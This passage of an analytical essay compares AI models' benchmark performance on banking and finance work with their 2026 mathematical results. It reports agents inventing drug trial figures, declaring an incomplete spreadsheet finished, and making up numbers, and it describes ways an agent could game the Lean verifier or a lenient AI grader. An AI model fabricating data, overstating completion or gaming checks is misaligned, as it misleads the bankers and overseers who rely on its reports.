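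Even a very able physicist spends months or years at a fund learning from its data and from colleagues who correct her mistakes, much as the investors corrected the open model at Bridgewater with their labels. Her background may well help her learn faster. Measuring how much faster would require comparing physicists with equally able recruits from other fields, and no fund appears to have published such a comparison.

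## How AI models perform on the work of bankers and financial analysts

The second premise is that professional finance is easier than scientific discovery. If this holds for AI, the best models should be able to do most of the work that banks and funds give their junior staff. Researchers have tested models on exam questions that take a person a minute or two, research questions that take up to about an hour, and assignments that take more than half a working week. The models pass the exams but still fall well short on the long assignments.

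### Exam questions

Investment analysts who want the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification must pass three exams of about four and a half hours each. The first level is multiple choice, with about 90 seconds per question. According to The Decoder's *Reasoning models now ace all three CFA exam levels*, the second level is based on case studies and the third includes written answers. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) tested six reasoning models on eight mock exams with 980 questions in total, and most of the models passed all three levels. Models improved quickly on these exams. The original ChatGPT failed the first two levels, GPT-4 passed the first but failed the second, and GPT-4o later passed all three.

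The exams are hard for people. Only half of the 11,269 candidates who took the third-level exam in February 2026 passed, although all of them had passed the first two levels (CFA Institute, 2026). The models' results are slightly less certain than they look, because CFA Institute doesn't publish its pass mark and the models may have seen similar questions in training. Even so, the second premise looks sound for exam questions. But these questions supply the facts, so they are more like science exam questions than everyday work in finance.

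### Questions about company filings

Finance Agent, a benchmark from Vals AI, tests the fact-finding that an analyst has to do first. *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the leader on version 2.1 on 19 November 2026, with 69.47 per cent, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85. The top twenty models were within seven points of each other. One of them, Muse Ember, cost 6 cents per question, compared with $4.83 for the leader.

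*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) reports how long experts took to answer 27 questions from version 2 of Finance Agent. The median time was 20 minutes for the easiest quarter of the questions and 60 minutes for the hardest quarter. Language models had judged which questions were harder, and their judgments agreed fairly well with the experts' times (rank correlation 0.67).

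The leader's 69 per cent is probably not the share of questions it answered perfectly. In *Hedge-Bench*, Cho, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain that version 2 gives partial credit, weighs errors by severity and treats some as dealbreakers. When only perfect answers counted, the leading models at the time of the paper (June 2026) scored below 40 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also built a broader benchmark of 220 questions, with an average of about 52 criteria each. It includes open-ended work such as finding companies that fit an investment idea. Claude Fable 5 met 49.2 per cent of the criteria. A system from Samaya AI scored highest, at 56.0 per cent, but Samaya built the benchmark and sells research agents to investors. Even the best systems met only 33 per cent of the criteria when searching for suitable companies, and 39 per cent when assessing an industry or a whole economy.

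The harness made a large difference on this benchmark. With only a web search tool, GPT-5.5 scored 20.7 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.0. When Zhang and colleagues gave them the Finance Agent harness, which adds tools for searching company filings, looking up market prices and doing calculations, GPT-5.5 rose to 43.5 and Opus 4.8 to 45.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with these tools than without them. So a forecast of GPT-5.5's finance score based only on its reasoning ability could have been wrong by a factor of two.

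*BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 928-question benchmark from Rogo, which sells AI software to banks and investors. One question is whether the software company Dayforce overstates its adjusted operating profit, if an investor treats software development as a real cost. The correct answer is that the profit falls from $410.5 million to $320.4 million. Models also earn points for the steps, such as using the right year and noticing which costs the company left out. The best system earned 58.8 per cent of the points, but every system got the final answer right on fewer than 45 per cent of the questions.

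Scores are much higher on *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a set of 230 real requests from NashNova Research. Quality scores ranged from 89.44 for simple retrieval to 79.18 for the most complex tasks. The benchmark has no reference answers and combines rubrics for each question with an audit that looks for invented claims. The gap between 79 on this benchmark and 49 on another finance benchmark may therefore reflect the grading more than the models' ability.

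### Five hours of a junior banker's work

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can produce the finished files a junior banker has to hand over, rather than just answer questions about filings. Its 100 assignments, which include buyout models in Excel and slide decks for clients, took bankers an average of five hours and up to 21. The benchmark comes from Handshake AI, which places experts inside AI companies to help train and test models, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. That gives the company a reason to emphasise how much models still have to learn from experts. The paper has some independent support, since *Work Agents* (2026) lists it among the papers of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences.

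To make the tasks representative, Lau and colleagues surveyed bankers about which assignments junior staff do and how valuable each one is, then based the mix of tasks on their answers. Each assignment has a rubric of about 150 criteria, weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 10 (critical). An AI grader opens the files, inspects the formulas and marks each criterion as met or not. It agreed with human graders 88.2 per cent of the time, slightly more often than two human graders agreed with each other.

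The best model in the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had a rubric score of 58.1 per cent. Its work on only 16 per cent of the assignments was good enough that bankers would expect to make light edits at most, and it met every critical criterion on 2 per cent. Bankers also rated a sample of the models' work directly and judged none of it ready to send. According to The Decoder, they thought 13 per cent needed light edits, 19 per cent moderate edits and 41 per cent a major rework, while 27 per cent was unusable. These results are for models from the spring of 2026 and earlier, and the newest models would probably do better.

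Some of the shortfall came from missing information, as in the Bridgewater study. Lau and colleagues asked bankers to add the definitions, conventions and layout rules that an experienced colleague would already know, and the models' scores rose significantly. Bankers could therefore get better work from these models by writing longer instructions, but writing them takes up some of the time they hoped to save.

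The models did not always score higher on tasks that require less thought. They averaged 57.5 per cent when identifying possible buyers for a company but 34.4 per cent on capitalisation tables, which record who owns how much of a company before and after a deal and are mostly careful bookkeeping. The benchmark has only three of these tables, so this contrast is weak evidence, but the average was similarly low, at 35.2 per cent, on the six merger-model assignments.

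Two broader benchmarks, GDPval and APEX-Agents, also include finance tasks. Lau and colleagues say these tasks take a human seven hours on average in GDPval and 1.4 hours in APEX-Agents. They object that bankers found such tasks too simple or artificial, and that only 17 per cent of the banking tasks in APEX-Agents require the agent to produce a file.

### Most of a week on a deal

The longest assignments are in *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Julius, a company that sells an AI tool for analysing data. It tests 22 model configurations on 21 tasks from investment banking and private equity (buying whole companies to resell later). The tasks take professionals an average of 27.1 hours each. Each task comes with a "data room", a folder with an average of 19 files, such as contracts, spreadsheets, emails and chat messages, and some of the files contradict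 each other. Experts wrote an average of 84 grading criteria per task, and graders assess both the finished work and the steps that led to it.

In one task, a buyer has to decide what to offer for a company called Corliss. The seller wants $50.5 million at completion and another $3 million if two new parts go into production. The request to the agent is only a few lines long and reads like a hurried message from a boss. The agent has to reconcile the company's revenue and earnings, decide which customers' business will last, compare the company with its peers and calculate how much each shareholder would receive. The reference solution is to offer about $50.8 million in cash, with no later payment.

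OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 57.6 per cent of the criteria. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 54 and 55, and the differences among these four models are too small to be statistically meaningful. Because there were so few tasks, Astra's score has an uncertainty range of 49.5 to 66.2. An average task has 84 criteria, so Astra would typically meet about 48 and miss 36. Hahn and colleagues let most models run in their developers' own harnesses, with web search, but switched off the tool for asking the user a question. These models therefore could not ask which of two figures to trust, as an unsure junior banker would have done.

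Success on one finance test is a poor predictor of success on another. Astra came first on DeepFinance but 31st on Finance Agent, with 60.43 per cent. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, came sixth on Finance Agent with 67.54 per cent but met only 29.8 per cent of the criteria on DeepFinance. Thirteen models appear under the same name on DeepFinance and among the top 38 on Finance Agent. The correlation between their ranks on the two tests is about 0.27, far below the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between pairs of benchmarks.

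This low correlation limits how well any science score could predict both. If a science test had a rank correlation of *r* with each finance test across the same models, the rank correlation between the two finance tests would be at least 2*r*² − 1. For *r* = 0.9, that minimum is 0.62. The observed correlation is 0.27, so *r* can't be higher than about 0.8 for both. The 0.27 may be too low, because it leaves out weak models that probably did badly on both tests. The Finance Agent scores are also so close together that small errors could change the order, and the two tests used different harnesses and settings.

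### Correct calculations from the wrong inputs

Arithmetic errors are rarely why models fail these tests. Hahn and colleagues describe a lending task in which agents correctly calculated how much a company could borrow, but started from the wrong earnings figure. In another task, agents applied all the rules for payments on a drug royalty to a sales forecast that omitted an entire sales channel. In both cases, the agents used the right formulas without checking the numbers they put into them.

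Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a statistical analysis. They divided the criteria into finding information, choosing definitions and calculating. Most of the remaining difference between models arose before the calculation. Once a model had the right sources and definitions, how well it calculated depended far more on the question than on the model. Calculation is the part of the job closest to mathematics, so getting even better at mathematics helps a model little if it still picks the wrong line from a filing. This weakens the inference from success on hard scientific tasks to competence at easier professional work.

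Agents also fail to use important evidence they find. In one acquisition task, the buyer could lower the necessary offer by $1.25 million by choosing a different closing date. Several agents noticed the buyer's right to choose the date, but every attempt by the frontier models missed the saving. Hahn and colleagues also found that agents made little effort to reconcile a finance director's view with an analyst's, and seldom challenged an assumption unless asked to. These lapses involve both building deal materials and judging what matters.

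Cho and colleagues tested that judgement more directly. Their employer, Trata, records phone calls in which two professional analysts discuss a company. The benchmark has 102 tasks based on these calls, and a model gets a perfect score on a task only if it covers every theme the analysts covered and reconciles conflicting evidence. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got a perfect score in fewer than 16 per cent of its attempts. It covered 56.4 per cent of the themes, compared with 47.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, a newer and more expensive model from the same company. However, the scores measure agreement with two particular analysts, so a model gets no credit for a good argument that neither of them thought of.

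Agents also made plainly technical errors on BankerToolBench. Lau and colleagues classified the errors of the agent that used GPT-5.4 and found that 41 per cent came from faulty code or formulas and 27 per cent from mistakes in reasoning, often due to a lack of banking knowledge. In 18 per cent of cases the agent gave up on finding data, and in 13 per cent it made figures up. One agent counted $75 million of expected cost savings from a merger as revenue. Another reported a company's revenue as $189.5 billion in one place and $201.0 billion in another.

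Claude Opus 4.6 produced some of the best-looking files in that test, but many of its spreadsheets had typed-in numbers where formulas belonged. If a client changed the purchase price, the rest of the page would not update, which the bankers consider unacceptable. Someone reading only the printed page might never notice the problem, so Lau and colleagues needed a grader that could inspect the cells.

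Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* includes 600 finance questions, and the highest finance score listed is 53.28, for Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark's main finding is that models often reach correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. Finance has nothing like a proof checker, so a missing step may go unnoticed until a lender or an investment committee asks where a number came from.

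### Weeks of research in a few hours

Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, gives a much more favourable account of AI in finance. NDTV reports that one of his colleagues built an agentic system that reads an academic finance paper, reproduces it, verifies the published results and runs the analysis on a sample of data. The system takes two or three hours, compared with about six to eight weeks for employees with master's degrees and doctorates. At 40 hours a week, the employees' work comes to 240 to 320 hours, roughly nine to twelve times the length of an average DeepFinance task.

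Griffin is more credible than most people who praise AI, because Citadel doesn't sell AI models and he had been a sceptic. At Davos earlier in the year, he said that AI output looks impressive but is "all garbage" on closer examination. He changed his mind when he saw Citadel use AI to finish work in days or weeks that used to take years of staff time. He doesn't plan to cut jobs, because Citadel has more problems than people to solve them.

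Someone who agrees with Griffin could also argue that the benchmarks are unfair because they require an agent to do the whole job alone, whereas a bank can have an employee correct a draft. In the ratings described in The Decoder's article, bankers said they would build on the AI's work in 69 per cent of responses, even though none of it was ready to send. On DeepFinance, GPT-6.1 Sol met 54.3 per cent of the criteria for an average of $1.17 per task, which is less than a banker earns in a few minutes. If correcting its work takes ten hours and starting from scratch takes 27, the bank saves 17 hours. However, nobody has measured how long correction takes on DeepFinance, and finding a wrong number in someone else's workbook can take longer than building a new workbook.

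The models are also improving quickly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, scored 29.4 per cent on BankerToolBench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, scored 53.6 per cent. The share of assignments completed acceptably rose from zero to 10 per cent. Someone who thinks success in science predicts competence in finance can therefore argue that finance is easier than scientific discovery and that models will close the remaining gap in time.

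Griffin's example is strong evidence about replicating finance papers, but that work is much closer to science than to banking. A finance paper usually states its hypothesis, data and statistical method. An agent then obtains the data, writes code and can partly check its work by comparing its results with the published tables. A banker working on a new deal has no published results to check against, and may also have to work out which of two emails is out of date or what the client will accept.

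So the Citadel system fits the idea that success in science predicts competence in finance, in the part of finance that resembles scientific work. It also supports the guess that reproducing a study is easier for AI than building a buyout model, even though reproducing a study takes people weeks and a BankerToolBench assignment takes them about five hours.

Griffin doesn't give the number of papers, the share that the system reproduced correctly or the time that staff spent checking its work, all of which a benchmark would report. Matching the published numbers isn't conclusive, because an agent could match them by repeating an error in the paper. A fair test would include some papers with deliberate errors and count how many of the errors the system found. Catching most of them would be a good reason to trust its other work.

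### The same models on science and banking tests

The version of Claude behind the Riemann proof has no published finance score, so comparing science with finance requires scores from other models. The table combines their scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test, with their rubric scores on BankerToolBench. The GPQA Diamond scores are the developers' published figures, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Science questions (GPQA Diamond), per cent correct | Banking assignments (BankerToolBench), per cent of weighted criteria |
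|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 53.2 |
| Grok 4 | 88 | 31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 29.4 |

Models that did better in science generally did better in banking too, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But the comparison covers only seven models, and the newer ones tend to be better at everything. A model's science score is also a poor guide to how high its banking score will be. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are one point apart in science but 21 points apart in banking.

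Every model scored at least 34 points higher in science, which seems to contradict the second premise. But the gap may only show that models do better on short questions than on long assignments, whatever the subject. GPQA consists of exam questions, and answering them is very different from making a discovery. The finance counterpart is the CFA exam, which models also pass. A fairer comparison would use a five-hour banking assignment and a five-hour laboratory analysis, graded with the same kind of rubric.

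The two columns also measure success differently. A science question is marked right or wrong, while a banking assignment can earn 58 per cent of the credit and still be useless to a client. GPT-5.4's score would fall from 58.1 to 16 if the table used the share of acceptable assignments, and to 2 if it used the share with every critical criterion met. Either measure would make the gap between science and banking look much larger. But one wrong input can cause a series of failed criteria. Hahn and colleagues warn against treating each failed check as a separate mistake in reasoning, so a model with a low rubric score may have made only a few mistakes.

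It is also hard to know what a good score would be. When researchers created GPQA, they tested people with doctorates in the relevant fields, who got about 65 per cent right. Hahn and colleagues report how long professionals take to complete the tasks, but not how many criteria a professional's work would meet. The share might be well below 100 per cent. When Lau and colleagues asked bankers to criticise the same files, the bankers pointed out very different flaws, so a competent banker could easily lose marks under a rubric written by a colleague. Astra's 57.6 per cent on DeepFinance would be close to human level if experienced bankers scored 65 per cent, but far behind if they scored 95 per cent.

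Finally, some benchmark builders chose tasks that models fail. Rogo accepted a question for its benchmark only if its own agent and at least one leading system from another company had got it wrong. This makes sense for a company that wants to measure progress, but it makes AI look worse at finance than it is. Suppose a model handles 800 of an analyst's 1,000 requests correctly, and a builder keeps only the other 200 for a benchmark. A newer model that handles the same 800 and half of the 200 would score 50 per cent on the benchmark, although it can do 90 per cent of the analyst's requests.

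BankerToolBench's mix of tasks is less open to this objection, because surveys of bankers determined it, but the objection still applies to its grading criteria. Before writing a rubric, each task writer compared their own work with that of a baseline AI agent. This helped the writers separate good work from bad, but it also made them more likely to include mistakes that AI typically makes and overlook those that a tired colleague makes.

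## Why solving an open problem differs from completing professional work

The fourth premise is that researchers have measured success the same way in mathematics and finance. This is false for most of the evidence people cite, because news about mathematics leaves out the failures that a finance benchmark counts. A system that was equally good at both could therefore look brilliant in mathematics and mediocre in finance.

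### The mathematical results of 2026

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a later project needed 1.2 million lines to formalize it in Lean, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) lists the result as an autonomous AI contribution, which suggests people mainly chose the problem and checked the answer.

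On 19 July, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he found with help from Claude Fable 5. On 1 August, OpenAI published results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which Quanta Magazine attributes to an unreleased model named Astra. In September, two projects reported progress on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, says that OpenAI wrote its results fully in Lean. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked with Alpöge, published three results with Lean-verified proofs but held back a fourth because its verification hadn't finished.

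In October, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. Some came with formal proofs in Lean, but *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the others could contain errors. People had posed many of the problems long before. For some of Erdős's problems, volunteers had also written the exact statement in Lean, which a model needs before it can produce a formal proof.

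The Riemann proof of 20 November was checked unusually thoroughly. The number theorist Andrew Sutherland confirmed that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms. Unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) also reports that two independent tools compared Alpöge's statement with the one already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. This ruled out his having proved an easier statement that resembled the hypothesis. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the programs that checked the proof have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect one.

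Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says he steered the search towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. One of Claude's ideas, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), was how long to make a chain of technical constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge admits he has only a limited command of some of the mathematics in his proof.

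Certifying a proof also differs from understanding it. The Fields medallist James Maynard called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human fully understands it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge should get the prize.

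### One success or every step

Suppose a model makes *n* independent attempts at open problems, each with a probability *p* of success. The probability that it solves at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model makes *n* = 200 independent attempts, each with a probability *p* = 0.02 of success, the chance of at least one success is about 98 per cent. On average, the model would succeed four times and fail 196 times. Its developer can announce the four successes, and mathematicians can use them regardless of how many attempts failed. Quanta Magazine reports that, within days of one AI solution to an Erdős problem, related techniques had solved other important problems.

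This works only if a verifier can pick out the four successes. If the verifier accepted every correct answer but also 5 per cent of wrong ones, it would accept the four correct answers and about ten wrong ones, so roughly 70 per cent of the accepted answers would be wrong. Lean accepts very few wrong proofs, and a mathematician can safely ignore everything it rejects.

A banker's deliverable, such as a merger model, works the other way round. If it has *k* steps, each correct with probability *r*, and the errors are independent, the probability that the whole deliverable is correct is

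*r*ᵏ

With *r* = 0.99 and *k* = 150, this probability is about 22 per cent, so a model that gets 99 per cent of the steps right would still produce a flawed deliverable nearly four times in five.

However, a proof also needs every step to be right, and the Riemann proof has about 17 million lines. Proofs differ because Lean can check each step while the AI is still working, so the AI can correct a mistake before building on it. If the merger model had such a verifier and the AI could retry each failed step once, the probability of getting a step right would rise from 0.99 to 0.9999. The probability of getting all 150 right would rise from 22 to 98.5 per cent, or to about 47 per cent if the verifier caught only half of the errors. A verifier therefore helps both to find the one good attempt among many and to stop small errors from ruining a long piece of work.

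### Counting the failures in mathematics

Terence Tao argued for counting failures in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. "Successes are announced and failures are not," he said (quoted in Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements a numerator without a denominator. Outsiders therefore don't know how many problems a company tried, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped.

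The denominator is the 68 conjectures in the benchmark, which I will call problems even though a few are parts or variants of the same one. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős's problems, selected the ones he considered most interesting and difficult among those still open in August 2026.

 

Adamczewski and Bloom let each model try every problem once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Yet solving even one would be news, and a model with a 3 per cent chance on each of 68 problems has an 87 per cent chance of solving at least one.

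Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and the number of solved problems rose from two to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, while the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000. The improvement did not come only from more attempts, because every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, which exceeded the original budget for a single attempt.

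Astra's successes were also concentrated in a few problems. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, and it succeeded in four of ten attempts at three others. It failed in all 172 attempts at the remaining problems. The formula with a single *p* for every attempt is therefore too simple, because some problems were within the model's reach and most were not. Trying many different problems is more likely to produce a discovery than trying one problem many times.

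When an AI fails on one problem, a mathematician who is free to choose can turn to another, but a banker can't. If the AI fails on a client's merger, the bank can't send the client a good analysis of a different merger. Someone who had named one of the 68 problems in advance and waited for Astra to solve it would probably have been disappointed too. The Riemann hypothesis is an important exception because people had named it as a target long before anyone solved it.

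Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them by OpenAI's October release. Those solutions came from outside Epoch's protocol, so they don't show how often a model would succeed on a fixed budget, but they do show that the 3 per cent score poorly predicted what AI developers could achieve within two months. The score may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean.

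The comparison with finance changes when both success rates are measured as a share of a fixed list of tasks. GPT-5.4 produced acceptable work on 16 per cent of the assignments in BankerToolBench, while Astra, a newer model from the same company, solved 3 per cent of a list of open problems. The standards differ, since a proof must be perfect and an acceptable banking file may need light edits, and Bloom deliberately chose hard problems. Still, this comparison gives no reason to think that finance is harder for AI than discovery, and it fits the second premise, that professional finance is easier.

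### Task length and reliability

METR's time horizons show how quickly reliability falls as software tasks get longer. On average, the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. Going from a 50 per cent to an 80 per cent chance of success means raising the log-odds by about 1.39, so the task length must be halved about 2.3 times (1.39/0.6). The 80 per cent horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon. A model that completes half of all five-hour tasks would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take about an hour. The gap varies between models.

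Employers often need a success rate above 80 per cent. If the same curve held at the extremes, the model's 99 per cent horizon would be about a minute and a half. Few tests have enough very short tasks to confirm this figure, but the horizon clearly gets shorter as the required success rate rises. A headline figure of five hours is therefore a poor guide to how much work someone could hand over without checking it.

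The curve also offers a test of *r*ᵏ. If the number of steps grows in proportion to task length and errors are independent, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, of four-hour tasks. METR's average slope gives 23 per cent, so success on long tasks is higher than the formula implies. This is probably because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so the model finds some long tasks easy and some short ones impossible. Agents can also notice and fix some of their own mistakes.

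### The same banking assignments three times

If models failed at banking work mainly because of random slips, they should fail on different assignments in each run. This can be tested because Lau and colleagues ran each model three times on all 100 BankerToolBench assignments. They counted work as acceptable if it earned at least 80 per cent of the weighted points on its rubric, a threshold they chose because bankers were 3.35 times as likely to approve of work above it as work below it.

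GPT-5.4 passed 16 per cent of the assignments in an average run and 13 per cent in all three runs. According to The Decoder, it passed 23 per cent at least once. If the three runs had been independent, it would have passed 41 per cent at least once (1 − 0.84³) and 0.4 per cent every time (0.16³).

With 100 assignments, the rounded figures fit only one split. The table compares it with what independent runs would produce on average.

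| Runs passed out of three | Expected number of assignments if runs were independent | Number implied by GPT-5.4's results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 77 |
| One | 34 | 10 |
| Two | 6 | 0 |
| Three | 0.4 | 13 |

GPT-5.4 could do a small group of assignments dependably, and it failed most of the others every time. Oddly, it passed no assignment exactly twice, but a small difference in how the researchers calculated or rounded the percentages would change that row without changing the main pattern.

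So unreliability alone doesn't explain most of the failures. The formula *r*ᵏ can still describe a single assignment, but *r*, the chance of getting each step right, must vary a lot from one assignment to another. With 150 steps, a model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes 86 per cent of deliverables without an error, but at 97 per cent it completes only about 1 per cent. If an assignment depends on a convention the model doesn't know, the model will fail in every run, though explaining the convention might help.

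One of GPT-5.4's failures looks like this kind of settled habit. A banker had asked for a spreadsheet on Datadog's possible purchase of the software company PagerDuty, with three ways of financing it. The agent wrote code to insert formulas into the spreadsheet but never used it. It did the calculations elsewhere and pasted in fixed numbers, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did. The work scored 22 out of 100.

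Other failures look more like chance. When a filing was unavailable on one assignment, the agent ignored instructions in an error message for listing the available filings, although it had used that tool earlier. On another assignment, it followed the same instructions. Another attempt might fix the first mistake, and GPT-5.4 passed ten assignments in only one of three attempts. But a bank could benefit from these successes only if a banker read all three versions and recognised the good one. Lau and colleagues point out that reviewing work in such detail takes too much time.

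FrontierMath Erdős shows the same clustering, with success on every attempt for two problems and failure on every attempt for most of the problems. In both fields, repeated attempts only slightly expand the set of tasks a model can do. But mathematicians can use a solution to any problem on the list, while a bank needs the model to complete the particular task it assigns.

### Why a verifier makes training easier

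Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt a model makes, and a verifier can supply it cheaply, without a person reading the attempt. The proof checker Lean does this for any problem that people can state formally, even if nobody knows the answer, so it can keep providing a training signal after a model has become better than its teachers.

The verifier must also withstand cheating, because training rewards whatever the verifier accepts. Adamczewski and Bloom describe several tricks an agent could use in Lean, such as proving a similar but easier statement, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or assuming the result. Their checking program compares the submission with a trusted copy of the statement, allows only the standard axioms, and replays the whole proof. A model whose proof passes these checks has solved the stated problem, whatever methods it used.

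Finance has a weaker and more expensive substitute. For BankerToolBench, 172 bankers spent more than 5,700 hours on 100 assignments, or about 57 hours each. An AI grader can then use the bankers' rubrics to mark new work in seven minutes and for about 50 cents per assignment. But in a test on 13 assignments, it passed 18.6 per cent of the criteria that human graders had failed, and 39.6 per cent of those about following instructions. A model trained against this grader could learn to produce files that only appear to follow the instructions.

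Even so, training on banking rubrics can work. Lau and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 80 of the assignments and tested them on the other 20. The smaller model's average score rose from 1 per cent to as much as 13, and the larger model's from 3 to as much as 14. They found no sign that the models had learned to trick the grader. These scores are far too low to be useful to a bank, and more than half of the training attempts scored zero, which left the models little to learn from. The experiment shows that models can be trained on finance tasks without a perfect verifier, though less efficiently, but not that the same method would raise a strong model's score from 58 per cent to 95.

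### What finance has instead

Unlike a mathematical problem in Lean, a banker's assignment seldom comes with a complete statement of what would count as a solution. Some of the information is scattered across files, only colleagues know some of the requirements, and a client decides at the end whether the work is good.

When the information for a task is scattered, an agent can miss some of it and still produce an answer that looks finished. In one BankerToolBench assignment, an agent had to make a sheet that a company could use to monitor its bonds and compare them with those of FedEx, Amazon and two similar firms. Four of the agent's five requests for filings failed. It repeated them unchanged, then declared the assignment complete with only one filing. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, would reject a proof with four missing parts, but nothing stopped the agent from submitting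 the incomplete sheet.

A file can also look complete because the agent invented the missing part. Another agent had to compare several drugs and cite a source for each figure. It found no filings on one of them, eblasakimab. It had noted that it shouldn't rely on memory, but it put specific clinical trial results into the slides anyway. A banker in a hurry might not check the figures for a little-known drug. The equivalent in mathematics would be an unproved assumption, which Lean's axiom check would reveal at once.

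Bankers have expectations they rarely state, such as being able to trace each important number back to its source. BankerToolBench has a category of criteria for this, and GPT-5.4 met only 53 per cent of them. A mathematical result can count as a discovery before anyone understands it, as the Riemann proof did. But a correct valuation would be close to useless if nobody could follow its steps, because the client's lawyers and lenders will ask where the price came from.

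The final judgement varies from person to person. When one banker gave an AI output one of the better ratings, a second banker rating the same output agreed well under half the time. Bankers comparing two files sometimes overlooked basic requirements, such as whether the key numbers in a spreadsheet came from formulas. A developer could train a model on thousands of such ratings, but it would learn from the bankers' oversights as well as their expertise.

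Mistakes also do more harm in finance. A failed attempt at an Erdős problem wastes at most $300 under Epoch's budget, and nobody acts on it. In 55 per cent of their ratings, bankers put the risk of a bad outcome, such as a lost deal or harsh feedback, at over 99 per cent if they submitted the AI's work unchanged. A bank therefore can't use the mathematicians' strategy of making many attempts unless it can find the bad ones before the client does.

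### The same division within science

If verifiers and clear problem statements matter this much, models should also perform unevenly within science, and mathematics may be an example. In August, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all the most famous problems AI had solved were settled by counterexamples rather than proofs. His examples are the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture and two of OpenAI's ten August results, including the first construction of a non-sofic group, which was a major goal in group theory.

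Counterexamples are often much easier to check than to find. For the Jacobian conjecture, a computer can use ordinary algebra to confirm that a proposed formula has the required properties. But Gowers, a Fields medallist, warned against making too much of AI's success with counterexamples. Models also find difficult proofs, and it isn't always clear what counts as a counterexample, because mathematicians can often restate a theorem as the denial of some general claim. The Riemann proof, three months later, was strong evidence against the theory that AI succeeds only by finding counterexamples. Gowers also argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would have produced a flood of results. OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs two months later looks rather like such a flood, though the proofs vary in importance.

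Models have more trouble with scientific work that involves data and a long series of choices. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the main results of 20 astrophysics papers, divided into 111 tasks. An agent received the data and a copy of the paper with the key numbers removed, and had up to six hours. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, averaged 22 per cent. The agent couldn't check its answers against the published numbers, so it had no verifier while it worked. This makes the test harder than Citadel's replication of finance papers, if Citadel's system could see the results it was trying to match.

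The agents did considerably better when Ye and colleagues counted the best of several attempts instead of the average, which suggests that unreliability matters more here than on BankerToolBench. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher, but the difference shows that results don't always cluster by task.

Work can also be hard when the question is precise and the answer is known. *PaperArena* (2025) tested agents on questions that require combining evidence from several scientific papers, and gave them tools for searching and reading. The agents averaged 38.78 per cent overall and 18.47 per cent on the hard questions, far below experts, partly because they used tools inefficiently and reasoned poorly. The task resembles an analyst's work comparing company filings, and agents had similar trouble with it even though the subject was science.

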